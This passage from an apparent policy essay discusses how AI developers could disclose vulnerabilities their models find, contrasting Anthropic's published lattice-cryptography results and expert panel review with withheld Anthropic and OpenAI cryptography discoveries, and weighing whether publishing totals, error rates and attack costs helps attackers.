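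Such a statement can establish that the finding is real, which a hash can't. The statement's value depends on what the independent party could examine. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that outside testers often get limited access to the model, little technical information and only days to work. For example, Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

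Developers worry that outsiders will leak secrets. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can mostly control this risk with methods common in other industries, such as confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire, records of who opened each file, and rooms where auditors read documents they cannot take away. These methods take staff time, but a company that can give an unreleased model to dozens of partners should be able to let a few reviewers read its reports.

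The six security firms that review Anthropic's findings already know the details, but the public sees their verdicts only as totals on Anthropic's dashboard. The firms could sign a short statement of how many findings they examined, who chose those findings and how many they rejected. If they also listed the hashes of those findings, readers could later check that the reports Anthropic published were the ones the firms approved.

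### The cryptography results of November and December 2026

Two sets of results that appeared within a week of each other show how much difference publication makes. Both are about weaknesses that unreleased AI models found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure.

Anthropic published the first set of papers on November 30. They concerned lattice cryptography, a leading way to protect data from future quantum computers. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had shown the results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of experts. Those members published CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the same day as the papers.

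The main result is a quantum attack on problems related to ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US encryption standards. For a lattice whose components have size *n*, and whose number of components is fixed, the attack takes about

*n*<sup>*c* log *n*</sup>

steps, where *c* is a constant. This grows far more slowly than experts had expected, which sounds alarming. But the formula leaves the constant open, and the standards use *n* = 256. With logarithms to base 2, the attack would take 2<sup>64</sup> steps if *c* were 1 and 2<sup>1024</sup> if *c* were 16. The panel worked from the actual algorithm and found that even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations would be far too few to break the weakest versions of the standards. Older attacks need much less computing and are already far out of reach. The standards also gain strength by adding components, with *n* kept at 256, so the slower growth in *n* does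 not directly help an attacker.

The panel expects the attack to improve and recommends that people continue moving to the new standards. A reader who saw only a headline about an AI breaking quantum-proof encryption could have concluded that the move should stop.

The second set is still secret. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. On December 5 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the discoveries were theirs and were unrelated to the lattice papers. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, did not affect the US post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public.

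| | Lattice results | Withheld results |
|---|---|---|
| Affected systems | Named | "Some" cryptography in current use |
| Method | Published | Secret |
| Cost of an attack | Far beyond reach | Unknown |
| Outside assessment | Expert panel, with reasons | Short statements by officials and companies |

Even the short statements were hard to interpret. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat", while a statement the same day by three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the NSA's full wording, which applies "significant threat" to the discoveries together with existing concerns about quantum computers and gives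 no date. A threat can be significant without being immediate, so both statements may be true.

Matthew Prince, who runs Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed and that the matter was urgent. He advised people to assume that it affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two of the main methods for securing internet traffic. British officials also confirmed an undisclosed discovery. These statements are good evidence that the weaknesses exist, but not of how serious they are. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that nobody has said publicly whether the discoveries break a system or only weaken the assumptions behind it. Johnson describes people who, without that information, feared that banks and much of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks.

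The companies had good reason to withhold the method, because replacing cryptography across the internet takes years. They could still have told the public more. A group like the panel that assessed the lattice results could read the proofs in confidence and say whether any known attacker has the resources to carry out the attack. The companies could also publish a hash of each proof, which would reveal nothing now but would later show what they knew by that date. The joint statement includes no hash, and the companies are withholding exactly when they made the discoveries, so outsiders can't check their claim that they told the government promptly.

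### Whether totals, error rates and costs are dangerous too

A developer might accept all this and still object that even summary figures help attackers. McCaslin and colleagues warn of "attention hazards", where publishing something draws malicious people to an idea they might have ignored. A criminal group that saw a low cost per working exploit would learn that the method is worth trying and how much to budget for it. Figures for each project or type of bug would show which software is weakest. In cryptography, the cost of an attack may be the most sensitive fact after the method itself. A foreign government would start looking for an attack at once if it knew the attack cost $10 million, but wouldn't bother if the cost were $10 trillion.

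The case for publishing is that a total covering hundreds of projects doesn't lead anyone to a particular line of code. A developer that has announced thousands of serious flaws has also already drawn most of the attention. Reporting the number of failed runs or false alarms would usually make the method less attractive to attackers. Anthropic has published candidate totals, review results and the rough cost of several searches while most of the flaws were still secret. Defenders also need these figures to decide how many people to hire and how quickly to replace old systems.

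The case for publishing is much stronger for broad searches of software. The danger is mainly in reporting results for small groups, since an attacker who saw "three critical flaws, none patched" beside the name of one small program would know where to look. Developers can avoid this by combining small projects into larger groups, or by waiting for the patches before publishing.

Cryptography is harder because a single discovery may affect a large part of the internet, and there are no other findings to hide it among. The panel that assessed the lattice results asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which cryptographic systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each. Companies can safely publish those figures for systems that resisted, and the figures are reassuring because a long, failed attack is evidence of strength. For a system that failed, an attacker could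 use the effort figure to estimate how much work it would take to repeat the discovery. The companies could give that figure to independent reviewers and publish only the reviewers' judgment of how urgently people need to replace the system.
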